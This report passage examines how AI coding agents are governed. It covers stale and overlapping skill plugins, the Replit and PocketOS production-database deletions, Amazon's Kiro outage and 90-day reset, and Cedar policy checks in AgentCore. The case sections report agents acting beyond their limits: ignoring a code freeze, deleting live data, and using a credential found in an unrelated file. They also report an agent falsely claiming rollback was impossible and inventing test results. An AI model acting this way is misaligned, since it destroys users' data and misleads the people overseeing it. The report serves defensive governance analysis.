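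Engineers installed the plugin once and kept that version until they noticed an announcement and updated it by hand. The plugin did not check for updates, and Yahoo could not tell how many people had old copies. The team merged 68 sets of changes in the project's first 57 days. At that rate, a month-old copy would have missed about 36.

Old copies of skills are a nuisance when skills only give advice, but they would be a more serious problem if skills also contained the permission rules, as Bakal proposes. If the company banned a dangerous command, an agent with an old copy would still read instructions to use it. The policy decision point that Hu and colleagues describe avoids this because it applies the current rules to every request.

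Updating every copy of a skill would not help if its contents were wrong. Outdated guidance also caused trouble in an internal wiki at Amazon, but an agent may act on a skill without anyone reading it first. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) tests whether agents can keep skills up to date as software changes, using 105 selected releases from 57 public projects. Each release made part of the existing skills wrong, with a median of 92 outdated lines, yet the skills still loaded without warning. Six leading agents received the old skills and a record of every change in the release, and had to correct the outdated lines without changing the rest. They scored between 29.9% and 69.7% on a measure that penalises both missed lines and needless edits. Some runs missed affected files, while others caught more errors but also rewrote correct text.

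A narrower check may work better. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) presents SkillGuard, which checks only the external details a skill depends on. For example, a changed version number matters in a list of required software but not in a comment. With the best model tested, SkillGuard found 76% of the problems in a set of known changes and raised no false alarms. In a study of 49 real skills, at least 86% of the problems it reported were genuine. Yahoo could run such a check regularly and send the results to each skill's owner. The check would probably miss changes that leave no technical trace, such as a manager's decision that releases now need a second approver.

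### Competing collections and company search

Several Yahoo business units publish their own skill plugins, and some of these plugins cover the same subjects. In one case, an engineer asked about a build system, the software that turns source code into a working program, and the assistant loaded a generic skill from another team's collection. A skill written for the engineer's own team would have given the right answer.

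*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reproduces this kind of mistake in an experiment. With 20 clearly different skills, selection was always correct. When half of the 20 closely resembled the others but did something different, such as averaging a list of numbers instead of adding them, accuracy fell by 18% to 30%. Han and colleagues found that agents with up to 30 skills rarely chose a wrong one and more often failed to open any. The results are compatible because Han and colleagues filled out their collections with randomly picked skills, which seldom resemble each other. The few wrong choices mainly involved broad, overlapping descriptions. Yahoo's separately written plugins are closer to the skills in the first experiment.

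If skills contain rules, an assistant that chooses the wrong skill also reads the wrong rules. Suppose one team's release skill requires a person's approval and a generic release skill doesn't. An assistant that loads the generic skill won't see the instruction to wait for approval.

Some engineers reported a different failure, in which the assistant searched Yahoo's internal documents before it consulted the skills. Yahoo had intended search only for questions that no skill covers. An assistant that starts with the original documents may learn how to create a database without seeing the link to the hardening skill.

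How often this happens probably depends on the model and the software around it. Han and colleagues found that in Claude Code, three of their eight models opened the right skill in only about a third of tasks, while the best did so in 97%. In Codex, the same three opened it in 65% to 71%. Putting the skill's full text into the agent's instructions from the start raised the rate for every model, but made little difference to how well agents followed a skill they would have opened anyway. Bakal concludes that the assistant's software should give skills priority over search instead of relying on the model to do so. That would ensure the agent reads the rules, but it could still break them.

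### GitLab's publishing rules

Yahoo had no agreed way to decide which team's version of a skill was authoritative. GitLab, which makes software for storing and releasing code, has a procedure for this in its public staff handbook. *Prompts are Process* lets anyone write a skill for personal use, but requires an owner and a review before the skill becomes the standard version for other people. The maintainers of a code repository own any skill that concerns only that repository. A department's head owns its skills and has an appointed "AI Transformation Owner" to maintain them. A suitable central department owns any skill meant for the whole company.

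Under these rules, Yahoo would probably keep the team's build skill in that team's repository, next to the code it describes. The rules would also identify who should fix an overlap with a company-wide skill, but the assistant could still load the wrong skill until the overlap was fixed.

GitLab's *Governance posture* is unusually clear about which limits its software can enforce. For skills in a repository, the version-control system records every change and the maintainers review it before merging. GitLab found no technical way to keep a department's skills in Claude within that department, so it relies on the owner to do so. In Glean, a workplace search and assistant product, GitLab could restrict an agent to one department.

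Both products now appear to offer more than GitLab describes. According to Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization*, customers on the Enterprise plan can bundle skills into a plugin and assign it to a group, and people outside the group don't see the skills. They can also require approval for every new version a user submits, and everyone who uses the skill then receives the approved version automatically. Reviewers see a warning if a skill resembles an existing one, though they can still approve it. These features would have helped Yahoo with old copies and overlapping collections. Glean now lets administrators choose which users and groups can create skills.

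Assigning skills to groups is a rule about identity, so these products are closer to Bakal's activation policy than Yahoo's keyword matching was. But the group settings take no account of the environment, the hour or an incident, and they control who sees a skill, not what an agent can do without it. Anthropic's *Manage plugins for your organization* warns that the groups are "not to act as a security boundary". If someone belongs to two groups with different settings, the more permissive setting applies. For example, if a company hides its deployment plugin from contractors but installs it for the web team, a contractor on the web team gets the plugin. To block a plugin, Anthropic advises making it unavailable to the whole company and then granting access to chosen groups, which is the refusal by default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. But if the web team is one of those groups,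 the contractor still gets the plugin, so the company would need a separate group for the team members who are allowed to deploy.

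## Two deleted production databases: Replit in July 2025 and PocketOS in April 2026

Yahoo's keyword matching did not test rules about time and environment, but two accidents involved those conditions. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a service for building and hosting software in a web browser, deleted a customer's live records after the customer had told it to change nothing. In April 2026 an agent working in staging for PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's production data. Both companies got their data back. Most of the evidence comes from the two founders, who also published explanations that the agents wrote when asked. The hosting companies confirmed the deletions but not every detail.

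### A freeze typed into the chat

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell business software. In July 2025 he was trying out "vibe coding", which means describing software in ordinary language and having an agent write the code. He had spent more than 100 hours over nine days on an app that stored records of executives and companies, and SaaStr published an account of the project. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack (2025).

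Lemkin had told the agent to observe what Fortune called a "code and action freeze", and SaaStr counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. The agent kept changing code. When some of its database queries returned nothing, it ran commands that deleted the live data, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 of companies. Lemkin posted about the loss on Friday, 18 July.

The freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions. Nothing else in Replit enforced it, so eleven warnings did not change the agent's access to the database. According to SaaStr's account, the platform had no way to enforce a true freeze.

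SaaStr considers a different fault more serious. The app used a single database for both development and live customer data, so an agent that was only supposed to be building the app was working directly on production records. Lemkin had assumed there were two databases.

### What the agent said, and what Replit confirmed

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had run commands without authorisation, panicked at the empty results and ignored an instruction to wait for approval. Tom's Hardware reported that it also rated its conduct 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophe. The agent claimed to have destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been building the app for nine days.

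Such statements are weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model writes its explanation afterwards from the text of the conversation, and an angry request for an admission is likely to produce one. Lemkin was able to check one of the agent's claims, and it was false. The agent told him that Replit's rollback function could not restore the database because every version was gone, but the rollback worked, according to a post by Lemkin that LatestLY (2025) reproduced. Fortune reported that he recovered the data "manually", which may mean only that he started the rollback himself.

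SaaStr describes the agent as trying to conceal the deletion, but it also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may simply have given a wrong answer. Missing documentation would not explain the invented test results and fake data that the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* entry mentions. The Stack was less sympathetic to Lemkin. It pointed out that he could have read about rollback in Replit's quick-start guide, and that he never published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Without those, outsiders can't tell how he worded the freeze or whether a later request seemed to lift it.

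In a 20 July post quoted by NDTV (2025), Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted data from a production database, and called this unacceptable. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation into what had happened. He did not endorse the agent's claim that it had panicked.

### Replit's changes

Replit began giving apps separate development and production databases that weekend. The feature was still in beta when Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* described it. Masad also promised better rollback and a planning-only mode. On 1 August, Replit (2025) gave the agent access to the company's documentation to address the false answer about recovery, and redesigned its database screen so users could tell the two databases apart.

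According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data from a read-only copy. Changes to the structure of the development database, such as a deleted column, reach production only when the user publishes the app. Replit flags any change that could remove data and waits for approval. The agent can therefore prepare a destructive change to production but can't carry it out alone.

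This protection covers the production database that Replit manages. If an app uses an outside database, with the connection details stored in the app's secrets, the user has to keep the production password away from the agent. The documentation also warns users against pasting the production connection details into a chat, because they include the password.

The planning-only mode lets a user discuss the app while the agent changes nothing. SaaStr welcomed it but doubted that it would enforce a freeze. That doubt seems justified. A freeze should bind everyone until a set time or until an authorised person lifts it, but planning mode ends when the user leaves it. A tired founder, or a colleague who hasn't heard about the freeze, could switch back and ask for an edit.

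### A staging task at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It stored its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. Its founder described the accident in a post on X (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent was the one built into the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

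Crane reports that the agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that two credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a database. It needed a credential to do so and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted, in production as well as in staging. The agent sent one request to Railway's API, the interface other programs use to control the service, and the production database was gone within nine seconds. The backups attached to the volume appeared to be gone too. The newest copy that Crane could restore was three months old.

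The evidence favours Friday, 24 April, as the date of the deletion, though some reports give 25 April. Crane posted on Saturday that it had happened "yesterday afternoon", and identified 23 April as the day before the deletion. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry and Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also give the 24th. The later date seems to come from confusing the deletion with Crane's post. Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (ABC News, 2026) dates the post to 25 April but then calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on the 25th too.

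When asked why it had deleted the volume, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether environments shared the volume or read Railway's documentation. It then listed the rules it had broken. Crane treats this as a confession and as proof that the safeguards in both Cursor's instructions and his own project rules failed.

Enforcing the agent's existing instructions word for word in software would not have saved the data. The rule that the agent quoted in full forbade destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and deleting a disk at a hosting company is not a git command, so a filter that enforced the rule as written would have let the deletion through. No filter could enforce another rule, never to guess, because a guess and a verified decision produce the same request.

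Railway confirmed much of the rest. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine, used it on a production volume and had no instruction to delete anything. The only evidence that the agent guessed is its own statement. Neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a statement when Tom's Hardware reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

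### A token with more access than its task

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower token was available. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab lists tokens for a whole account, a workspace and a single project, and says that a project token can cover just one environment. Crane's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required.

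Crane was therefore mistaken about environments, but the complaint about operations seems fair. As Abdelwahab describes them, none of the three kinds of token separates permission to change a domain from permission to delete a disk, although Railway does offer finer permissions to outside applications that act for a user. Web domains usually belong to live services. If Crane's did, even a carefully chosen token, restricted to PocketOS's production environment, would have let the agent delete the same volume.

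Railway did enforce rules about deleting volumes, but they protected deletions made through its website. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes that process. Railway requires an administrator, asks for a second proof of identity if the account has one set up, emails the administrators and waits 48 hours, during which they can cancel. A request through the API skipped the wait. The code in the post also deletes at once if the instruction to delay is missing, the reverse of the safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended.

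Railway's staff knew about the gap. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident, another customer lost production data in the same way (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). Two volumes conflicted, and the customer deleted the wrong one through the API. An employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour period applied only to deletions made on the website.

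The customer's post doesn't mention an agent, so people evidently confuse volumes too. This complicates Abdelwahab's argument that agents are the new element because a person knows what "production" means even when the API treats it like staging. An agent adds the risk that it will search unrelated files for a credential and use it within seconds, on a task for which nobody gave it one.

### The recovery

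On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of them. PocketOS restored its three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping customers reconstruct bookings made after that backup from payment histories, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were still being billed although their accounts were missing from the restored data.

When Crane wrote the post, 30 hours had passed and Railway had not yet said whether recovery was possible. Leib describes this period as 30 hours of chaos, but the full disruption lasted about two days, until Crane announced on Sunday that Railway had the data. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the backups 30 minutes after connecting with Crane. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps offsite copies for disasters, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups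 look unavailable.

Other customers may not get the same help as Crane, whose post had millions of views. Railway had told the customer of 13 April that the deletion was permanent. Some months later, in *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, it told another customer, shkumbin, that it reserved its recovery tools for catastrophic platform failures.

Railway has since changed the API so that deletions made through it also wait 48 hours, and has delayed the deletion of backups. It also promised to make the scope of each token clearer. The 48-hour wait appears to have lasted. In a later support thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon complained that deleted volumes were still visible, and learned that they were in the 48-hour period and that Railway had emailed a link for restoring them.

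Cooper also pointed to Guardrails, another product, which lets administrators forbid other team members from taking certain actions. At the time it had two rules, both about exposing services to the public internet, so neither would have prevented the deletion.

### Which rules would have prevented the deletions

SaaStr had stated a relevant limit based on time, and PocketOS had stated one based on environment, but software did not apply either company's limit to the request that deleted its database. The table shows what several rules would probably have done if software had enforced them.

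| Enforced rule | SaaStr | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| No changes during a freeze | Prevents the deletion | No effect, since Crane reports no freeze |
| No agent may change production | Unworkable with one shared database | Prevents it if the check covers Railway's API |
| The agent receives only a staging credential | No effect with one shared database | No effect if a broader token is within reach |
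| The domain token works only for domains | Not applicable | Prevents this deletion |
| Deleted volumes stay recoverable for 48 hours | No effect on records deleted inside a database | Allows the deletion but makes it reversible |
| The agent has no skill for managing databases | No effect | No effect |

To enforce Lemkin's freeze, Replit would have had to store it outside the conversation, in a setting the agent could not alter, and refuse every change while the setting was on. The freeze would have to cover code as well as data, because an agent that cannot delete records directly might edit the app to delete them. A check before every tool call can enforce the freeze if all the agent's actions pass through it.

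An ordinary change window would have been a poorer substitute. The window could have been open when SaaStr's agent ran its commands. Even if PocketOS had strictly banned Friday changes, Railway's API would have had no record of the ban.

The environment rule fails at SaaStr because development and production shared one database. If Replit had labelled it "production", the agent could not have built the app, and if Replit had labelled it "development", the rule would have allowed the deletion. With separate databases, the rule is simple, and the same mistaken commands destroy only test data. Separation does not enforce a freeze, however, so the agent could still have rewritten the code that Lemkin wanted left alone.

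PocketOS had separate environments, but the agent's token could reach production even though the agent believed it was working in staging. The check has to use Railway's record of where the volume belongs, not the agent's description of its task. Relying on the agent to know its environment failed again in July 2026. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that an agent running Claude Opus 5 confused production with a test environment and destroyed a database, and that backups saved only part of the data.

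A rule based on identity would have been hard to enforce with the same token, because Railway could not tell the agent's request from one sent by Crane's own scripts. Restricting the token to domains avoids this problem because the restriction applies to anyone who holds the token. Keeping the token out of files that the agent could read would also have prevented this deletion, but that depends on finding every forgotten copy.

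The 48-hour delay is the least demanding of these rules because it requires no information about who is asking or why. It works only if somebody notices the deletion in time, as Crane did within minutes. It also protects only whole volumes, and a database can be emptied without deleting the volume that holds it. SaaStr's agent deleted records inside a database, and the remedy was a rollback to an earlier version.

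Withholding a skill would not have prevented either deletion. SaaStr's agent already had access to the database, and commands for deleting records appear throughout the public code that models learn from. The PocketOS agent built its own request using a token and a general ability to run commands. The tool-subset condition of Badhe and colleagues would have blocked little, because almost any coding agent is permitted to use a tool that runs commands.

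Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's own tools, which stage destructive changes for review, and its skills, which explain what an environment is. Those might have led the agent to a safer repair. But Abdelwahab acknowledges that the agent bypassed existing protections by calling the API directly, and it could have bypassed these tools the same way. At SaaStr, a skill with rollback instructions could have corrected the agent's claim that the data was lost.

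## An agent with an engineer's permissions: Amazon, December 2025 to March 2026

Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was working with an engineer's own access when a service went down in December 2025, whereas the PocketOS agent had used a token that nobody had given it for the job. The service, AWS Cost Explorer, shows customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, what they are spending. Amazon launched Kiro in July 2025 and sells it as well as using it internally. In March 2026 a series of outages hit Amazon's shopping site, and an AI tool played a part in at least one of them. Much of what outsiders know about these events comes from anonymous employees and leaked documents, and Amazon disputes some of it.

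### Two accounts of the December interruption

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to GeekWire's summary of the story, engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes, and the tool decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times also reported that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them. Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had been involved in another disruption in recent months. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue and had not intervened.

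Deleting and rebuilding an environment is a normal repair in development, where it can be quicker than tracing a fault, but in production customers lose the service until the rebuild is finished.

Amazon replied the next day that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told Reuters, whose report appeared in The Standard, that the region was in mainland China. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

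The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not give its length. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. Amazon called the report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. The company was therefore denying only that the second event affected AWS.

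The remaining dispute is over the cause. Amazon is right that the role would have let a person delete the same environment, but a person might not have chosen to. In April 2026, AWS itself explained to customers on its security blog that developers have broad permissions because they recognise production resources and can judge what is safe to delete, whereas an agent with the same role acts without that judgement. If Kiro did delete the environment, the outage required both a role that allowed the deletion and an agent that chose it, so "user error" and "AI error" could both have contributed.

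Amazon has also not said whether the engineer approved the deletion or someone had configured Kiro to act without asking. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default, and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". Those permissions could have let the deletion go through, but they would not have stopped Kiro from asking first.

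### Why no rule could tell the agent from the engineer

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on for a limited session. A coding assistant on a developer's machine normally uses the developer's configured credentials, so its requests arrive under the developer's role. Fisher and Galluzzo describe this problem of borrowed credentials. A rule such as "agents may not delete anything in production" would not have worked, because the agent had no separate identity to check.

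AWS's current guidance, *Agent identity and permission management*, ranks organisations on five levels of maturity and puts those that reuse roles across agents and people on the lowest. It warns that an agent taking on a user's role gets all of that user's permissions for the session.

AWS has since introduced a way to mark agents' requests, which it described in March 2026. It relies on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. When an agent reaches AWS through an MCP server that AWS runs, the server attaches a marker that the caller can't forge. An administrator can then let a role delete files but refuse any deletion that carries the marker. The table shows how such a rule would treat the same deletion when the request reaches AWS by different routes.

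| Route of the deletion request | What AWS sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer types a command | Engineer's role | Allowed, as intended |
| The agent goes through an AWS-run MCP server | Engineer's role and the marker | Blocked |
| The agent runs the engineer's command itself | Engineer's role | Allowed |
| The agent uses its own role, which cannot delete | Agent's role | Blocked on any route |

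The third row is a serious gap, because coding assistants such as Kiro can usually run commands directly, and AWS acknowledges that the marker does not cover requests made that way. The sample rule treats every unmarked request as a person's, which is the opposite of the default Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. Requiring proof that a person is present would be safer in principle, but an agent using an engineer's logged-in session might have that proof too.

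A separate role for the agent is more dependable. If Kiro's role had let it read Cost Explorer's configuration but not delete the environment, AWS would have refused the deletion no matter how Kiro sent the request. AWS recommends such roles, but developers still choose which credentials to put in an assistant's settings. A security team can cap the permissions of any role, though a cap on an engineer's own role also restricts the engineer. The agent must also have no access to the engineer's credentials, or it may find and use them, as the PocketOS agent did.

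After December, Amazon introduced "mandatory peer review for production access" and other safeguards that it did not list. The peer review rule does not require Amazon to tell agents from people. The Stack noted that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for an agent. The word "access" is also ambiguous. A colleague who reviews each change would see a deletion before it happens, but one who reviews an engineer's request for access would approve it before anyone knows what Kiro will do with it.

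Having a colleague review each change would be better protection, provided they read it carefully. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget she would go further and suggested that engineers should not generally be able to run commands in production, with or without AI. An agent that inherited an engineer's role would then have far fewer permissions.

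### Advice from an outdated wiki

Four high-severity incidents hit Amazon's shopping site in one week of March 2026, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. During one of them, on 5 March, customers could not check out or see their account information or product prices for about six hours.

Amazon said that none of the incidents it reviewed involved AI-written code, and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless described the cause as unrelated to AI, and said its systems had let a user error affect more than it should have.

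Internal documents suggested a larger role for AI. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a briefing for a meeting on 10 March. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The two versions alone don't show whether the deletion corrected a mistake or removed something embarrassing.

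NDTV, relaying another outlet's report on internal documents, gives figures for two of the outages. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times at checkout, which led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, contributed to the problem. If Amazon is right that only one incident involved AI, this was probably the one with the outdated wiki. The outage of 5 March led to 6.3 million lost orders, more than 50 times as many, and had no reported connection to AI. It followed a production change that someone had deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. Amazon already had a rule requiring that process, but its software evidently did not enforce it.

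The wiki incident involved a different weakness, which is that an access rule can let a tool open a page without establishing that the page still describes the system correctly. Nobody has suggested that this tool should have been denied access to the wiki. A policy could account for outdated pages by treating the date someone last checked a page as one of its attributes, like its owner or level of secrecy. The policy might let a tool use an unchecked page for background but not for advice on a production change. Someone would have to check the pages and record when they did so. The date of the last edit is a poor substitute, since correcting a spelling mistake makes an old page look current.

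By Amazon's account, the tool gave advice and the engineer acted on it, so even a strict policy on the tool's actions would have had little to block. A check on every tool call would have found a permitted request to read a page, followed by a text answer. The engineer made the harmful change with their own permissions, so a rule about agents would not have applied.

A check on the change could have helped, whoever proposed it. Software could have compared the advice with the live system's settings before the engineer applied it, or released the change to a small share of customers first, as Bakal's deployment skill does. A gradual release would not have corrected the advice, but it would have limited how far the error spread, which was the problem Amazon acknowledged.

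Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommends forcing agents to cite up-to-date sources. A link and a date would at least have shown the engineer how old the page was. The paper is less convincing when it calls the incident a hallucination and blames a basic limitation of language models. Amazon's description fits a tool that misread the page, but it also fits one that read an old page accurately. A new employee could have made the same mistake, and so could an agent with one of Yahoo's outdated skills. Amazon says it has updated its internal guidance, which may prevent a repeat of this error, but other pages will go out of date.

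### The 90-day reset

After the outages, NDTV reports, Amazon introduced what internal documents called a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 Tier-1 systems. Before making a change, engineers had to get two people to review their work. They also had to use an internal tool for documentation and approval, and an automated system that applied Amazon's central reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the shopping site's infrastructure, described the measures as temporary and as "controlled friction".

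The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems* reports that each system on the list had had several incidents affecting orders since the previous year, and that the new measures added to existing policies. The reset therefore depended on a service's tier, its history and the date. These conditions resemble those in Bakal's activation policy, but Amazon tightened its rules because of past incidents, while Bakal's rules respond to an incident in progress.

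Bakal has no rule for returning a skill to closer supervision after a failure, and a reset of this kind could supply one. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* similarly advises companies to extend an agent's autonomy one type of operation at a time as evidence accumulates, and to bring back human oversight when the evidence warrants it. It also warns that people approve requests by reflex when there are too many, which is a reason to require two-person review only for a limited list of systems.

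It is unclear whether Amazon enforced the reset or only stated it. The change of 5 March had already bypassed an approval process, and requiring a second reviewer doesn't help if a change can skip review. To prevent that, Amazon's deployment software would have to block any change to a listed system without two recorded approvals. NDTV reports that engineers had to use the approval tool, but not what happened if they didn't. The published accounts also don't explain how an engineer could make an urgent repair at night, when two reviewers might be hard to find.

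### Amazon's denial

The Financial Times reported a different restriction, under which junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for all AI-assisted changes (summarised in The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*). Amazon denied this to Fortune. Its own post also said that any suggestion it had "introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools" was false.

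This denial is consistent with the reset if the reset applied to every change on the listed systems. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes the reset as covering software changes in high-impact areas and doesn't mention a limit to AI-assisted work. If a junior engineer uses Kiro to change a listed payment system, the reset requires two reviewers, just as it does for a colleague who writes the code by hand. On a system outside the list, the reset doesn't affect either engineer, while the rule reported by the Financial Times would require approval only for the one using Kiro.

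The denial is accurate only in this narrow sense. Engineers who used AI on the 335 systems still faced a new approval requirement, although using AI did not trigger it. AI may also have been one reason for the reset. Roytburg, citing CNBC, reports that Treadwell acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established and wrote that the company would introduce "controlled friction".

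The reset was also the easier rule to enforce. Software can check whether a system is on a list, but it can't reliably detect whether an engineer had help from AI. In the wiki incident, the engineer acted on an AI tool's advice, and the change contained no AI-written code. A rule for AI-assisted changes would have covered that change only if the engineer had declared the advice.

### After the 90 days

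If the reset began in the week of the 10 March meeting, it was due to end in early June. Amazon does not appear to have announced whether it ended then, continued or became permanent. Treadwell had promised "more durable solutions" alongside the reset, including fixed rules and safeguards that use agents. The company has not published a comparison of outages before and after the reset.

Amazon chose systems that had recently had several incidents, and some would probably have had fewer in the next 90 days even without new rules, because a bad run seldom lasts. Similar systems outside the reset would therefore make a better comparison than the same systems' own past.

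A fixed end date keeps an emergency measure from becoming permanent through neglect, but it also lifts the restriction even if nobody has fixed the underlying fault. Amazon could instead have kept two-person review on each system until its deployment software blocked unapproved changes. The restriction would then have ended only once the weakness behind the largest outage was fixed.

Amazon continued to promote AI in the meantime. In *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, a memo published in October, Terkowitz (2026) urged any engineers not yet using AI in their daily work to start as soon as possible. Terkowitz also acknowledged that Amazon had sometimes measured teams by their use of AI tools or their number of code changes, and that treating these figures as targets could do harm. Two-person review tends to reduce the number of changes, so teams judged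 on that number would have had a reason to want the reset to end.

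## Rules checked before every tool call: Cedar and Amazon's AgentCore

SaaStr had a freeze and Amazon had an approval process, but no software applied either rule to the action that caused the damage. AWS sells a service called Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore that checks each action before it happens. AgentCore is AWS's collection of services for running agents. Policy became generally available in thirteen regions on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Companies write its rules in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS developed for access decisions.

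### Where the gateway intercepts a call

An agent sends its tool calls to the AgentCore Gateway instead of directly to the tools. The gateway identifies the caller, requests a decision from a policy engine and forwards the call only if the decision is "allow". In Hu and colleagues' terms, the gateway is the enforcement point and the engine is the decision point. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that calls are checked there because a model can make mistakes or be manipulated by attackers, so it should not enforce its own limits. Administrators can also change a rule without editing the agent's code.

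Once a company attaches a policy engine, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. It also hides any tool that the rules would always deny from the agent's tool list. If an agent guessed a hidden tool's name and called it, the gateway would still block the call. Bakal's activation policy similarly withholds skills, but an agent can often do the work without them. AWS warns that if the gateway's role lacks permission to consult the policy engine, all calls fail, even those a rule permits.

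The engine can run in ENFORCE mode, which blocks calls that the rules don't allow, or in LOG_ONLY mode, which records the engine's decisions but lets every call through. AWS recommends starting in LOG_ONLY mode to find mistakes in the rules, but the engine won't stop violations until the company switches to ENFORCE.

The check also covers only traffic that passes through the gateway, so it would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which called Railway directly.

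### Three rules in Cedar

Suppose the company with the "like" button runs one gateway in front of its development tools and another in front of its production tools. It wants three rules. First, the development agent may use every tool on the development gateway:

```
permit(
  principal == AgentCore::IamEntity::"DevAgent",
  action,
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"development"
);
```

The production agent may use only two tools on the production gateway, one that reads a service's status and one that deploys:

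```
permit(
  principal == AgentCore::IamEntity::"ProdAgent",
  action in [
    AgentCore::Action::"Release___get_status",
    AgentCore::Action::"Release___deploy"
  ],
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"production"
);
```

And nobody may deploy to production during the holiday freeze, from 19 December until 4 January:

```
forbid(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Release___deploy",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"production"
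) when {
  context.system.now >= datetime("2026-12-19T00:00:00Z") &&
  context.system.now < datetime("2027-01-04T00:00:00Z")
};
```

The principal is the caller, the action is the tool and the resource is the gateway. If one of these words stands alone, the rule applies to all callers, tools or gateways. The short names in quotation marks replace the much longer identifiers that AWS requires.

AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains how the engine combines such rules. Cedar denies a request if any forbid rule matches it. Otherwise, it allows the request if at least one permit rule matches and denies it if none does. The order of the rules makes no difference.

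Cedar therefore has a fixed way to resolve the conflicts that Hu and colleagues leave to "metapolicy". This makes the outcome predictable, but it means a new permit rule for emergency repairs cannot override the freeze. The company would have to write the exception into the freeze itself, with an "unless" clause. That clause only stops the freeze from applying, so another rule still has to permit the repair.

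### One request during the freeze

On Monday 21 December at 11:00 UTC, the production agent tries to deploy version 4.2 of the website.

1. The model outputs a call to the deployment tool, with the website and the version number as inputs. The software that runs the agent sends the call to the production gateway with the agent's credentials.
2. The gateway checks the credentials and assembles a request for the policy engine: ProdAgent, the deployment tool, the production gateway, the two inputs and the current time.
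3. The engine compares the request with the rules. The development rule doesn't match, because both the agent and the gateway are different. The production rule matches and would permit the call. The freeze also matches, because the tool, the gateway and the date all fit.
4. A matching forbid rule decides the outcome, so the engine returns "deny". The deployment tool never receives the call.

The same request succeeds at 11:00 on 4 January. A request from this agent to delete a database fails on any date, because no rule permits it.

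The engine checks each call separately, and a standard Cedar rule can't take earlier calls into account. The freeze can therefore leave a release half finished, as the closing of Bakal's change window could. The production rule also needs a rollback tool, which the freeze should not block. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a newer language that adds rules about an agent's previous steps.

### Which facts the system supplies

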